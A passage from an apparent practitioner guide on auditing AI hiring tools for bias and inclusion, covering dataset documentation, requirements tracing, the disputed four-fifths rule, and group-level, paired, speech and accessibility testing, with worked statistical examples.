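The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, are a detailed attempt to turn these concerns into a standard. They contain 29 items in two parts, one on how people who create health datasets should document their contents and limits, and one on how people who use the datasets should identify and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities.

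The researchers began with a review of existing standards and a survey, then used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds and see revised versions in between. 194 participants from 25 countries voted and commented on 32 proposed items. There were three online rounds and a final meeting of 26 people, where an item needed at least 70% of the votes. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public helped guide the work. Alderman and colleagues report that more than 350 people from 58 countries gave input, including through interviews and a public consultation. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a later account, instead gives that figure for the voting rounds.

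Agreement among experts is good evidence that the items are reasonable and widely applicable, but it doesn't show that following them makes an AI system less biased. Alderman and colleagues intend the items to prompt investigation, not to serve as a checklist.

Every dataset has limitations, so missing information about them is itself a limitation. This principle also applies to hiring, where an assessor should give more credit to an employer that reports "we have only 40 successful applicants from group B" than to one that reports no known problems.

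### A consent-based image dataset

Sony AI's FHIBE, which Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, is an example of a test set built with consent. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Africa accounts for 45% of the images and Asia and Oceania for 41%, whereas North America and Europe dominate many older datasets.

Sony AI worked with companies that recruited participants to submit photographs of themselves. The consent forms explained how others would use the images and the sensitive data. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony AI has committed to replacing withdrawn images as far as possible. The median payment was 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

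Participants in the dataset described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. The paper's supplement lists the ancestry options. Participants had to give a region, could add a sub-region and could choose more than one. Hired annotators marked details such as the outlines of faces and bodies. Each annotation has an anonymous code for the person who made or checked it, along with that person's age, pronouns and ancestry if they chose to disclose them.

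The researchers used the images to test existing models on eight tasks, such as detecting faces and checking whether two pictures show the same person. Models tended to do best for people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They tended to do worst for people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied. For example, one face detector did worst for a group of men of African ancestry, and another for a group of men of European ancestry.

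The detailed labels also helped explain some gaps in accuracy. Three face-comparison models were less accurate for people who use "she", which the researchers traced to greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model more robust to changes in hairstyle, without collecting more pictures of women.

Two older general-purpose models also showed bias. CLIP, which matches images with text, gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but 38% of those who use "she". BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, sometimes responded to a neutral question about someone's occupation with a stereotype such as "drug dealer".

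FHIBE has limits as a test. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of only nine images each, too few for firm conclusions about most of them. Many models also did better on FHIBE than on images from the web, probably because its subjects tend to be close to the camera and centred. Good results may therefore overstate how well a system works in ordinary conditions. The researchers collected information on disability but published only totals to protect privacy, so outsiders cannot use FHIBE to compare results for disabled and non-disabled people.

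The cost explains why such datasets are rare. Sony AI collected 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each image it published, not counting the part-time work of 25 staff. A large company can afford this for a test set, but not for the many millions of images that developers use to train models.

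If the hiring tool analysed video interviews, the employer could use FHIBE to check the part that detects faces. If the tool read written applications, the employer could copy FHIBE's approach on a smaller scale and pay volunteers to submit test applications.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Communities can have interests in data that individual consent does not cover. Zowghi and da Rimini quote a definition of Indigenous data sovereignty as "Indigenous control over the protection and use of data" from Indigenous communities, including statistics and cultural knowledge. This control is collective, so a community could object to a company building a product from recordings of its language even if a hundred members had each agreed to share them.

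The question bank asks whether a team explores data sovereignty "from and with the perspectives of those whose data is being used". An employer could answer yes after a single meeting. It would be better to ask which community body agreed to the use, what it agreed to and how it can withdraw. The assessor can then check several things:

- whether the data include information from or about Indigenous people, even if the employer did not set out to collect it
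- whether a written agreement covers ownership, reuse and any benefits for the community
- whether the people who signed it had authority to speak for the community
- where the data are stored, and who can open, copy or delete them
- whether the community saw the results before publication and could challenge them

The list includes data storage because governments and companies usually build and manage it on their own terms, as CSIRO's guidelines point out. A community that formally owns its data has little control over it if only the employer can open the files.

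Sovereignty can also conflict with representation. If Indigenous applicants make up 1% of the employer's records but 4% of its applicants, the employer may want more data about them, but a community body may refuse. The employer should accept the refusal, report that its evidence for this group is weak, and have a person review those applications instead of relying on the tool's score. The assessor should not mark the gap simply as a failure to collect enough data, since that would pressure the employer to ignore the refusal.

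### Models with undisclosed training data

Many employers would now build a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose language model, so the assessor would have two sets of data to examine. The employer can produce the 10,000 past applications it used to adapt the model, but it may know almost nothing about the text the supplier originally trained the model on.

The questions about purpose, representation, labels and consent still apply to the supplier's data, and a refusal to answer them counts as a failure. The assessor should report on the employer's records and the supplier's data separately, because a good score for the employer's records is not evidence about the quality of the supplier's data.

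Removing names from applications is also weaker protection than it seems. Alderman and colleagues cite research showing that algorithms can infer attributes such as race without being trained to do so. A language model could make similar inferences from a school, a club or a turn of phrase.

The employer should ask the supplier to summarise the training data, disclose any known weaknesses for particular groups and give notice before the model changes. In the EU, the amended Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and other help. This requirement also covers general-purpose models under open-source licences. It gives the employer some bargaining power once the high-risk rules take effect, but does not guarantee access to the training data. The supplier may argue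 that documentation and testing access are enough.

Without the data, the assessor has to rely more on tests of what the tool does. Xiang and colleagues found biases in CLIP and BLIP-2 by testing the models' answers. Outsiders can detect some problems this way, but tracing them to a cause is harder. The test applications should be new and unpublished, because the model's training data may include public examples. The employer should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model, even if the employer's own records have not changed.

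## Assessing the development process

An applicant on the employer's panel might explain that the hiring tool penalises people for career gaps. This advice helps only once the team turns it into a requirement that an engineer can build and a tester can check. An assessor evaluates the development process by following such requirements from the first design to the tool in use.

### Writing a requirement

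Software teams often write requirements as user stories, which describe a feature from the viewpoint of someone who needs it. In *AI for All: Operationalising Diversity and Inclusion Requirements for AI Systems* (2023), Bano, Zowghi and colleagues adapted the format for diversity and inclusion. The table fills in their template for the hiring tool and adds a pass condition. An artifact is something the team builds or uses, such as a model or a dataset.

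| Part of the template | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| As a (diverse role) | As a mother returning to work after three years, |
| I want (action, process or artifact) | I want the scoring model |
| to (predicate or behaviour) | to ignore the gap in my work history |
| so that (rationale) | so that it judges me on my skills. |
| Added: pass condition | Copy 200 past applications, keeping the same jobs and total experience but adding a three-year gap. At most two copies may land on the opposite side of the cut-off from the original. |

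Bano and colleagues set two rules for these stories. Either the role or the behaviour must refer to a protected attribute, though the group need not be a minority. The project owner must also control whatever the story requires them to change. For example, an employer that buys its model can write a requirement for its own tests before purchase, but not for the supplier's training data.

Without a pass condition, an engineer could delete one field from the data and call a user story finished. *ReqEvolve* (2026), a study of software that changes its own code to meet users' requests, used yes-or-no criteria because a user story can be implemented in several valid ways. A program passed only if it met all of them.

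The pass condition above counts changes to the shortlist because even a small drop in score matters to an applicant just above the cut-off. It can't be the only requirement, since a tool that gave everyone the same score would pass.

### Tracing a requirement

The assessor can now check what happened to the requirement at each stage. A good set of records might look like this:

| Date | Stage | Record |
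|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Requirement | The story, its pass condition and the name of its owner |
| 20 February | Design | A decision to remove "months since last job" from the model's data |
| 14 April | First test | Eleven of the 200 copies change sides, so the tool fails |
| 28 April | Redesign | The team finds that the model infers gaps from job dates, and replaces the dates with total years of experience |
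| 12 May | Second test | No copies change sides, so the tool passes |
| 1 June | Release | A sign-off that lists the requirement and the test result |
| 1 September | Monitoring | An update brings back job dates, six copies change sides, and the employer withdraws the update |

It helps to trace in both directions. The assessor can start from the applicant's advice to find out whether it changed the tool, and from the finished tool to ask why the model receives no job dates. An engineer who saw only the code might think the missing dates were a mistake and restore them, as happened in September.

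An assessor with limited time could trace five requirements, including one that failed its first test and one that the team rejected. Each test result should include the version of the tool it applies to. The assessor could also ask which metrics the team used to validate its fairness requirements, a question from the interview study *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025).

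Buscemi and colleagues provide a model for linking these records. They connect each requirement to a published source, a method of checking it and the part of the system to check. For example, they link inclusive design to the web accessibility standard WCAG 2.2 and a check that the system supports assistive technologies. They class this check as a control rather than a test, but the employer should also watch people use the form with their own assistive software.

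### How the researchers tested the template

Bano and colleagues condensed a literature review and a set of guidelines into 23 themes, such as accessibility and bias in data. They then gave the themes and the template to four experts, three women and one man, all active researchers in relevant fields. The experts wrote user stories for two invented systems. One recognised employees' faces to let them into an office and log their hours, and the other was a voice-controlled assistant for medical staff.

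After each session, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same material and asked for at least one story per theme. They published samples of 24 stories from the experts and 13 from the model.

The experts' stories were more concrete, such as one about a firefighter in heavy uniform and another about a health professional giving voice commands in noisy wards. GPT-4 wrote more about familiar attributes such as race, gender and religion. It also covered an elderly employee and a health worker with impaired hearing, neither of whom appears in the experts' published sample. Bano and colleagues reasonably conclude that people and models can complement each other.

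Some of the experts' stories are poor requirements. In one, a developer wants the face recognition to be as inclusive "as possible", but no test could show that the system has failed to meet this requirement. In another, a chief executive wants reports on employees' off-site hours. Bano and colleagues list occupation as the diversity attribute, but it is hard to see how these reports would include anyone. They could even harm the employee in another story, who wants the system to allow for smoking breaks.

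This was an early trial. No group wrote requirements without the template, so the trial can't show that the template helped. The comparison with GPT-4 is based on the researchers' own reading of the stories, and nobody built a system from them.

### Why guidelines are hard to build from

Bano and colleagues developed the template partly because they found existing guidelines circular, too specific about certain attributes and techniques, or not specific enough. They also object that some guidelines ignore limits on resources. Their criticism is more credible because Zowghi, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote many of the guidelines.

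The paper gives no examples of these faults, but the chapter by Zowghi and da Rimini has several. Guideline P6 recommends designing models with diversity and inclusion in mind, partly by setting metrics for "diversity and inclusion elements", which is close to circular. Under P9, teams should understand values "holistically", but the guideline doesn't specify what an engineer should do differently. D8 covers labels for beards and makeup in detail, which is irrelevant to a tool that reads written applications. Under P14, teams should obtain informed consent to product features from affected stakeholders, which would be a large task with 2,000 applicants.

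The template only partly solves this problem. It requires a team to name a group and something to change, but "As an older applicant, I want the model to be fair" meets both requirements and is still vague.

### Later work

In *A Vision for Operationalising Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2023), Bano, Zowghi and Gervasi proposed a tool that would interview simulated personas and turn their answers into user stories. The tool was meant to help developers show which concerns they had addressed and how these had influenced the design. However, a requirement based on a simulated persona would trace back to a model's prediction of what someone needs. The researchers described early results as encouraging but published no data.

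Other researchers have tested how well models write user stories in general. Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* that models' stories were broadly comparable in quality to people's but met the quality criteria for acceptance less often, regardless of model size. In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025), a study at an IT consulting company, GPT-4 and Llama wrote better-formed stories than the company's analysts, but the analysts' stories were rejected least often. Newer models may write better stories, but someone will still have to supply the reasons applicants gave up on this employer's form.

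These studies did not test whether the inclusion template leads to a better system. The evidence is stronger for another method, GenderMag, in which a team goes through a product step by step as a fictional user. One user avoids risk and prefers to follow a set process, while another enjoys experimenting with technology. At each step, the team asks whether their user would take the next action and know that it had worked.

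In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025), Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues followed three teams that used GenderMag on their own AI products, one involving a game and two for growing wine grapes. The teams found 83 instances of barriers specific to AI products, and their fixes covered 47. An assessor would want to know what happened to the other 36. Anderson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a game revised with GenderMag was more inclusive for its users than the original. GenderMag suits the employer's application form and the recruiters' screen, but it can't show whether the scoring is biased.

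### Where a recruitment company struggled

*Diversity and Inclusion in AI for Recruitment* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the template with staff at SEEK, a large online job marketplace in the Asia-Pacific region. Product owners, data scientists and specialists in responsible AI met at its Melbourne office to discuss a badge that tells job seekers they may be a strong applicant for a role and a feature that summarises job advertisements. The researchers supplied some user stories, and staff wrote more and voted on which to prioritise.

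The staff could not easily check how the badge affected minority groups, because collecting protected attributes during hiring is legally sensitive and voluntary surveys produce small, unrepresentative samples. SEEK evaluated the summaries by how closely they matched human-written ones, so a model could score well by repeating human bias.

The votes also reflect who cast them. Among the published stories on job summaries, the most popular was written from the viewpoint of an employer seeking a diverse range of candidates, and it received six votes. A story about an older job seeker who wanted to know whether a company welcomed older workers received one vote. Staff votes can show what staff find useful or easy to build, but they are a poor measure of which problem harms applicants most.

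About six months later, the researchers interviewed eight participants:

| Response | Participants out of eight |
|---|---|
| More aware of diversity and inclusion in AI | 6 |
| Better able to put it into practice | 3 |
| Would support a guided process for using the guidelines | 7 |
| Thought the workshop had made a positive contribution | 5 |

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviewers asked whether the workshop had contributed to "real-world improvements", but the paper reports the five positive answers as support for the workshop's contribution to discussions. Many participants had seen no tangible results. Two of the paper's five authors also worked at SEEK, and the paper acknowledges that participants may have given socially desirable answers.

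Participants blamed missing demographic data, lack of time and competing business priorities. One said some team members saw responsible AI training as a burden. None of the eight recalled seeing the workshop's notes and recommendations afterwards, so the lack of follow-up may have contributed as much to the poor results as the guidelines did. An employer could avoid this by adding each agreed story, with an owner and a deadline, to the list of work its engineers already use.

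### What practitioners report

The survey in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, by Malik, Bano and Zowghi of Data61, suggests that other organisations have similar difficulties. It ran from October to December 2024 and received 61 responses. The researchers recruited respondents through industry networks, professional associations, internal mailing lists and social media. Of these, 77% worked in development, 36% in management and 16% in governance, with some in more than one role. Just over half had one to five years' experience, 67% were men and 70% identified as Asian.

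| Subject | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Diverse data reduces bias in AI | 87% |
| | Diverse teams reduce bias in AI | 67% |
| Data practices | Anonymising data | 62% |
| | Using data from diverse groups | 54% |
| | Bias audits of data | 41% |
| When organisations consider diversity and inclusion | Before and during development | 59% |
| | After development | 41% |
| How they evaluate a system | Ongoing monitoring | 51% |
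| | External reviews | 23% |
| | Regular audits | 21% |
| Policies on diversity and inclusion | Fully in place | 18% |
| Main barriers | Recognising and reducing unconscious bias | 57% |
| | No clear guidelines | 54% |
| | Lack of good demographic data | 49% |
| | Inconsistent enforcement across teams | 41% |
| | Fitting the work into existing workflows | 25% |

The fall from 59% to 41% after development is a difference of about 11 people. A real decline is plausible, because a team often moves to another project once it has released a system. But 51% said their organisations used ongoing monitoring to evaluate inclusiveness, more than the 41% who said they considered diversity and inclusion after development. Some respondents may have been thinking of monitoring during development, or understood the questions differently.

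The gap is larger between the 87% who believe diverse data reduces bias and the 41% who report bias audits. This may simply be because a junior developer can't order an audit. The paper first describes the 41% as people whose organisations carry out audits, but later as people who believe audits can ensure diversity and inclusion. The first description fits better because the figure appears among the results on current practices.

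The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common any practice is across the industry. Even with 61 randomly chosen people, the margin of error around 41% would be about 12 percentage points. These respondents were volunteers, and people who care about inclusion may have been more likely to answer, so the real error could be larger. Some may also work for the same organisation. The survey measures what individuals think their organisations do, and it can't show whether any of these practices made a system less biased.

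Comparisons within the sample are even weaker. Malik and colleagues describe scepticism about diverse teams as common among men, who made up 67% of the sceptics. But there were only about six sceptics, and men also made up 67% of all respondents, so these figures don't show that men were more likely to be sceptical.

The survey is most useful to an assessor as a source of questions. The employer should be able to produce its latest check on the released tool as easily as its original design documents.

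### Recording trade-offs

Some requirements conflict, and the team has to choose between them. Suppose recruiters who cannot see applicants' names or groups decide which of the 2,000 applicants deserve a place on the shortlist. The team then counts how often two models agree with them:

| Model | Group A (1,600 people) | Group B (400 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,440 (90%) | 280 (70%) | 1,720 (86.0%) |
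| Second | 1,392 (87%) | 320 (80%) | 1,712 (85.6%) |

The second model makes eight more mistakes overall, with 48 more in group A and 40 fewer in group B. If the team records only the overall accuracy, the first model looks slightly better and nobody can see how the choice affects group B. The kind of mistake matters too. A recruiter can turn down a wrongly shortlisted applicant at interview, but may never look at an application that the tool wrongly rejected.

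Zowghi and da Rimini advise teams to weigh accuracy within groups, fairness, transparency and how easily people can interpret a model. They warn against correcting unfair results by randomising predictions in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. Similarly, in hiring, adding group B applicants to the shortlist at random would raise the group's selection rate, but two equally good applicants could get different results by chance.

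Bano and colleagues give two other examples of conflict. Explaining a system openly can expose private data, and adding features for many kinds of users can make it too complex for people who are less confident with technology.

A good record of a trade-off includes:

- the options the team considered, including not using the tool for this job
- the results for each group, with the number of people and the kinds of mistake
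- what affected people said about the options
- who decided, when and why, and who disagreed
- what result would make the team reconsider, and when it will next check

The entry "We balanced accuracy and fairness" meets none of these criteria. A better entry would state that the head of recruitment chose the second model on 20 February because the first was wrong about 30% of group B. It would also state that the lead engineer objected to the second model's extra mistakes in group A, and that the team will review the decision after 500 more applications.

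EU law will require part of this record once the high-risk rules apply to recruitment tools. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, the technical documentation must cover the main design choices, the reasons for them and any assumptions about the people the system is for. It must also describe trade-offs in the technical solutions a developer adopts to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A decision to drop a feature that disabled applicants had asked for might fall outside that wording, but the employer should still record it.

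### Signs that inclusion work came late

A requirement dated later than the test it is supposed to govern can be a sign that the team fitted the requirement to the result. If the outcome changes for nine of the 200 copies in April and a requirement from May allows ten changes, the team has probably done this. A late requirement is reasonable if the test uncovered a problem that nobody expected, but a design change and a new test should follow it. The assessor should check the dates in the system that stores the team's code and documents, because anyone can type an earlier date at the top of a page.

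*A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), a review of material written by practitioners, recommends that teams agree early on what fairness means for their system. In the 2023 chapter, CSIRO advised stakeholders to look for systemic problems such as racism and ageism at the start of the design stage. It now advises doing this earlier, at the start of the "Pre-Design stage".

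Another sign is that no specific person owns the work. In their first process guideline, Zowghi and da Rimini recommend a project owner with suitable expertise and resources. Each inclusion requirement also needs an owner, below the senior manager accountable for the whole tool. If the document names only "the team", the assessor can ask who would have to fix a failed test and whether that person has time set aside for it.

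The assessor should also compare the tool's specification from before the consultation with the one the employer released. If they are identical and no log explains why the team rejected every suggestion, the employer probably consulted people after making the decisions.

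## Testing how the system treats different people

A team can follow every requirement it wrote and still not know how its tool treats applicants. The question bank may not help, because many of its system questions concern whether a team looks for bias rather than how much it found. For example, Shams and colleagues ask whether the team evaluates and adjusts its bias mitigation during training and implementation. An employer could truthfully answer yes and support the answer with a report, even if the report showed that the mitigation had failed.

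The researchers left out some of this information when they turned guidelines into questions. CSIRO wants a model's specification to record "how successful mitigation was", but the matching system question covers only the sources of bias. The practitioner survey in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* has a similar gap, as its question on systems covers how organisations evaluate them but not the results. Buscemi and colleagues class fairness metrics as a test but set no passing value. They check only whether someone has applied the metrics across protected groups.

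An assessor can close the gap by requesting a result, the number of people behind it and the version of the tool:

| Subject of the bank's question | What to request |
|---|---|
| Evaluating bias mitigation | Selection and error rates for each group, before and after the mitigation, on the same applications |
| Listing sources of bias | The size of each source's effect and the test that measured it |
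| Reflecting different cultures | Scores for the same application with local and foreign qualifications |
| Accommodating different abilities | How many people using each assistive technology finished the form without help |

System questions carry little weight in a total score, so the most important of these results should be minimum requirements.

### Selection rates by group

Disaggregated testing measures a system's performance separately for each group instead of only on average. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 564 of the 2,000 applicants, or 28%. It shortlists 480 of the 1,600 people in group A (30%) and 84 of the 400 in group B (21%). Group B's rate is nine percentage points lower than group A's, or 0.70 times as high.

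For last year's applicants, the gap is a fact. To judge whether the tool would treat future applicants the same way, the analyst has to allow for chance. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary from one set of applicants to another, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,600 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 400) ≈ 0.023

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 14 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the tool isn't necessarily at fault, because the two groups may have had different qualifications.

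### The four-fifths rule

A ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, the best-known threshold for selection rates. Under this rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), US enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disproportionate harm to one group. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. To reach 80%, the tool would have had to shortlist 96 people from group B, 12 more than it did.

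The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, traces this kind of liability to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The Court held that such practices could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

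The ratio is useful as a warning sign, but it is a poor basis for a final judgement. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.86, so the employer can be fairly sure that the tool favours group A, but not that the long-run ratio is below 0.8. The same result would pass the ten-point convention.

The ratio also depends on the cut-off score. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell-shaped curve with the same spread, but group B's average is lower by 0.28 standard deviations. This would produce the rates of 30% and 21%. Changing nothing except the cut-off has a large effect:

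| Cut-off | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10.0% | 5.9% | 0.59 | 4.1 points |
| Current | 30.0% | 21.0% | 0.70 | 9.0 points |
| Lenient | 60.0% | 48.9% | 0.81 | 11.1 points |

The lenient cut-off passes the four-fifths rule even though it has the widest gap. An assessor should therefore ask for both the ratio and the gap, along with the cut-off that produced them.

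An employer can also make the ratio look better by measuring a later decision. If recruiters hired 48 people from group A's part of the shortlist and 12 from group B's, the final hiring rate would be 3% for both groups and the ratio would be 1.0, even though the tool had given group B proportionally fewer interviews. US agencies can examine individual parts of a selection process in some circumstances, but an assessor of an AI tool should always measure the tool's own step.

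The rule applies only to race, sex and ethnic groups. An analyst can calculate the same ratio for age or disability, but the regulation sets no threshold for either.

### The dispute over the rule

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results regardless of an employer's likely intent. It argued that this pushes employers to make decisions based on race. One of its examples is the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The department had to choose between keeping the results, which might bring a discrimination claim, and discarding them because of race. It discarded them, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination.

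The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But federal agencies are moving away from the Guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In its agenda, the EEOC projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. National Law Review notes that rescission would not bind other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from the rules for the federal government's own hiring on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

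An employer can still calculate selection rates, but it needs to be careful how it responds to them. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, even a change that treats everyone alike is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A US employer that finds a racial gap should therefore take legal advice before changing its tool, and record any job-related reason for the change, such as evidence that the tool overlooks capable people. Selection rates can't provide that evidence, because they don't show who deserved a place.

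### Error rates by group

To measure errors, the employer needs a judgement to compare with the tool's. Suppose recruiters who cannot see the scores or applicants' groups review all 2,000 applications and decide who deserved a place on the shortlist:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who deserved a place | 480 of 1,600 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Correct decisions by the tool | 1,360 of 1,600 (85%) | 342 of 400 (86%) |
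| People on the shortlist who deserved a place | 360 of 480 (75%) | 63 of 84 (75%) |
| Deserving applicants the tool missed | 120 of 480 (25%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |
| Other applicants the tool wrongly shortlisted | 120 of 1,120 (11%) | 21 of 300 (7%) |

The tool looks fair on two of these measures. Its overall accuracy is almost the same for both groups, and shortlisted applicants from each group are equally likely to deserve a place. But the tool misses 37% of the deserving applicants in group B, compared with 25% in group A. This 12-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points, because only 100 people in group B deserved a place.

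The table also helps explain the nine-point gap in selection rates. If the tool had made each kind of mistake as often in group B as in group A, it would have shortlisted about 107 people from group B, or 27%. About three points of the gap therefore come from the recruiters' view that fewer people in group B deserved a place. The other six come from the difference in the tool's error rates, the part engineers can work on.

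Even a well-built tool cannot usually satisfy every measure at once. Suppose a share *q* of a group deserves a place, and the tool shortlists a share *t* of those people and a share *f* of everyone else. The group's selection rate is then:

*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*

If *t* is 75% and *f* is 10% for both groups, the tool has the same error rates in both. But *q* is 30% in group A and 25% in group B, so the selection rates are 29.5% and 26.3%, and 76% of those shortlisted from group A are qualified, compared with 71% from group B. The employer could equalise the selection rates by giving group B a lower cut-off, but the error rates would then differ, and using separate cut-offs may be unlawful.

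The test plan should name the most important measure before anyone sees the results. For a shortlisting tool, this is probably the share of deserving applicants it misses, because they lose their chance of an interview. The selection rate is still worth reporting because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who deserved an interview. If the reviewers undervalue foreign qualifications in the same way the tool does, the error rates won't show the problem.

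### Small and intersectional groups

Suppose group B is an ethnic minority and 40 of its members are women over 55. The tool shortlists six of them, or 15%, which is half of group A's rate. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small groups than the usual formula, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%.

The upper end of the interval is just below group A's 30%, so there is some evidence that these women do worse than group A, but the difference could be tiny or very large. The evidence that they do worse than the rest of group B is even weaker, because the selection rate for the rest of group B, 22%, is well inside the interval. If the tool had shortlisted four more of these women, their ratio to group A would have been 0.83 instead of 0.50.

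With only 40 people, a significance test would probably miss even a serious difference between these women and the rest of group B. Even if an employer could truthfully report "no significant difference", it should instead publish the count, "six of 40", and the interval, unless the group is so small that individuals could be identified.

It can also look for better evidence. If the tool stays the same and later rounds of hiring bring the total to 24 out of 160, the interval narrows to between 10% and 21%. In the meantime, a recruiter could spend a day or two reading the 34 rejected applications, which might reveal a shared cause, such as qualifications the tool doesn't recognise.

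Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the tool treated everyone alike and an analyst made 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The plan should therefore list the main groups in advance. If an unexpected gap appears in another group, the analyst should run a new test rather than ignore the result.

### Changing one detail at a time

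An analyst can also test for bias without waiting for more applicants. In a paired test, the analyst gives a system two inputs that differ in only one attribute and compares the results. Cowgill and colleagues did this when they entered candidates who were identical except for gender. The method suits language models because anyone can rewrite a prompt, the text that a model receives. An employer could use it on a model that scores applications as follows:

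1. Choose 200 applications with scores close to the cut-off, where a small change can affect the outcome.
2. Make two versions of each, changing only the attribute, for example by using a man's name in one and a woman's in the other.
3. Run each version several times and record the most common outcome, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.
4. Repeat the test with two names that suggest the same gender and background, to find out how often an irrelevant change affects the outcome.
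5. Count the changes in each direction.

Suppose that 170 of 200 pairs have the same outcome. In 22 pairs, only the man reaches the shortlist, and in eight, only the woman does. If the tool were equally likely to favor either name, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. Overall, the man is shortlisted 14 more times in 200 pairs, a difference of seven percentage points. Reporting only that 30 outcomes changed would hide the direction of the bias.

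Systems that write text need a scoring guide as well. If a man and a woman with the same experience ask an employer's chatbot what salary to request, each answer may look sensible until someone compares the two figures. When answers can't be compared as figures, reviewers who don't know which version they are reading can mark whether each reply is correct, complete and polite. They should also record refusals, because a model may refuse to help one group more often even if its replies are never offensive.

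A paired test shows only whether the detail it changes affects the result. A name can suggest class or age as well as gender or ethnicity, so the cause of a difference may be unclear. A tool that ignores names but marks down foreign qualifications would pass a test on names, yet could still shortlist 30% of one group and 21% of the other. Paired tests and selection rates therefore work best together. Selection rates can reveal a difference between groups, and paired tests can then check possible causes, such as names, qualifications or career breaks, one at a time.

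### Language, dialect and speech

People may also get worse results because of how they write or speak. To test a chatbot for job applicants, an assessor could prepare 100 questions with known answers and ask them in each language the employer supports. Fluent speakers should write the questions, because machine translation can make them sound more standard than real ones. If the chatbot answers 95 correctly in English and 83 in Vietnamese, the assessor should also read the 17 wrong answers in Vietnamese, because some mistakes are more serious than others. A wrong closing date could make someone miss out on a job, but a wrong answer about parking would not.

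Paired tests can also check whether a tool treats dialects differently. Two writers describe the same work experience, one in standard English and the other in a regional dialect. The tool should give both versions the same score unless the job requires a particular style of writing.

Speech recognition is usually measured by its word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaces, leaves out or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words the person said. Shams and colleagues warn that voice recognition may fail to understand people with speech impairments if they had no input into its training. An average can hide this failure. If the error rate is 5% for 45 speakers and 40% for five speakers with speech impairments, the average is only 8.5%.

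The word error rate also weights every mistake equally. If an applicant says "I have never failed a safety check" and the software leaves out "never", the error rate is only one word in seven, but the meaning is reversed. If a tool scores recorded interviews, the assessor should also run it on a corrected transcript of each interview. Any difference between the two scores is the effect of the recognition errors on that applicant's score.

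### Access with assistive technology

Automatic checkers can detect some faults in an online job application form, such as a missing label, but they can't determine whether a disabled person can apply. To find out, the employer should ask people who rely on assistive technology to use their own devices to find a vacancy, fill in the form, upload a document, correct a mistake, request an adjustment and submit the application. An observer can record whether they finish without help, how long they take and where they get stuck.

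One blind tester who can't reach the "submit" button is enough to prove that the form has a fault, so the employer should repair it after the first report. Even if ten out of ten testers complete the form, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, so the employer should not describe it as accessible to everyone.

Time limits can also exclude people. If a form expires after an hour, a screen-reader user who needs 70 minutes cannot finish it, even if every button works and most applicants need only 20 minutes. If the tool scores video interviews, the test should also include people with unusual speech, eye movements or facial expressions, because they may be able to use the interface but still receive an unfairly low score.

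CSIRO recommends recruiting testers with different needs and abilities, and bringing in new people for successive rounds. This is good advice, since people who have tested a form before already know how to get around its faults.

### Barriers in what the system shows people

How a system presents its results can also put users at a disadvantage. Anderson and colleagues define an "AI inclusivity bug" as a problem in the information an AI product gives its users that disproportionately disadvantages some of them. The three teams in their field study, published in 2026, looked for these bugs by using GenderMag to go through their products as a fictional user.

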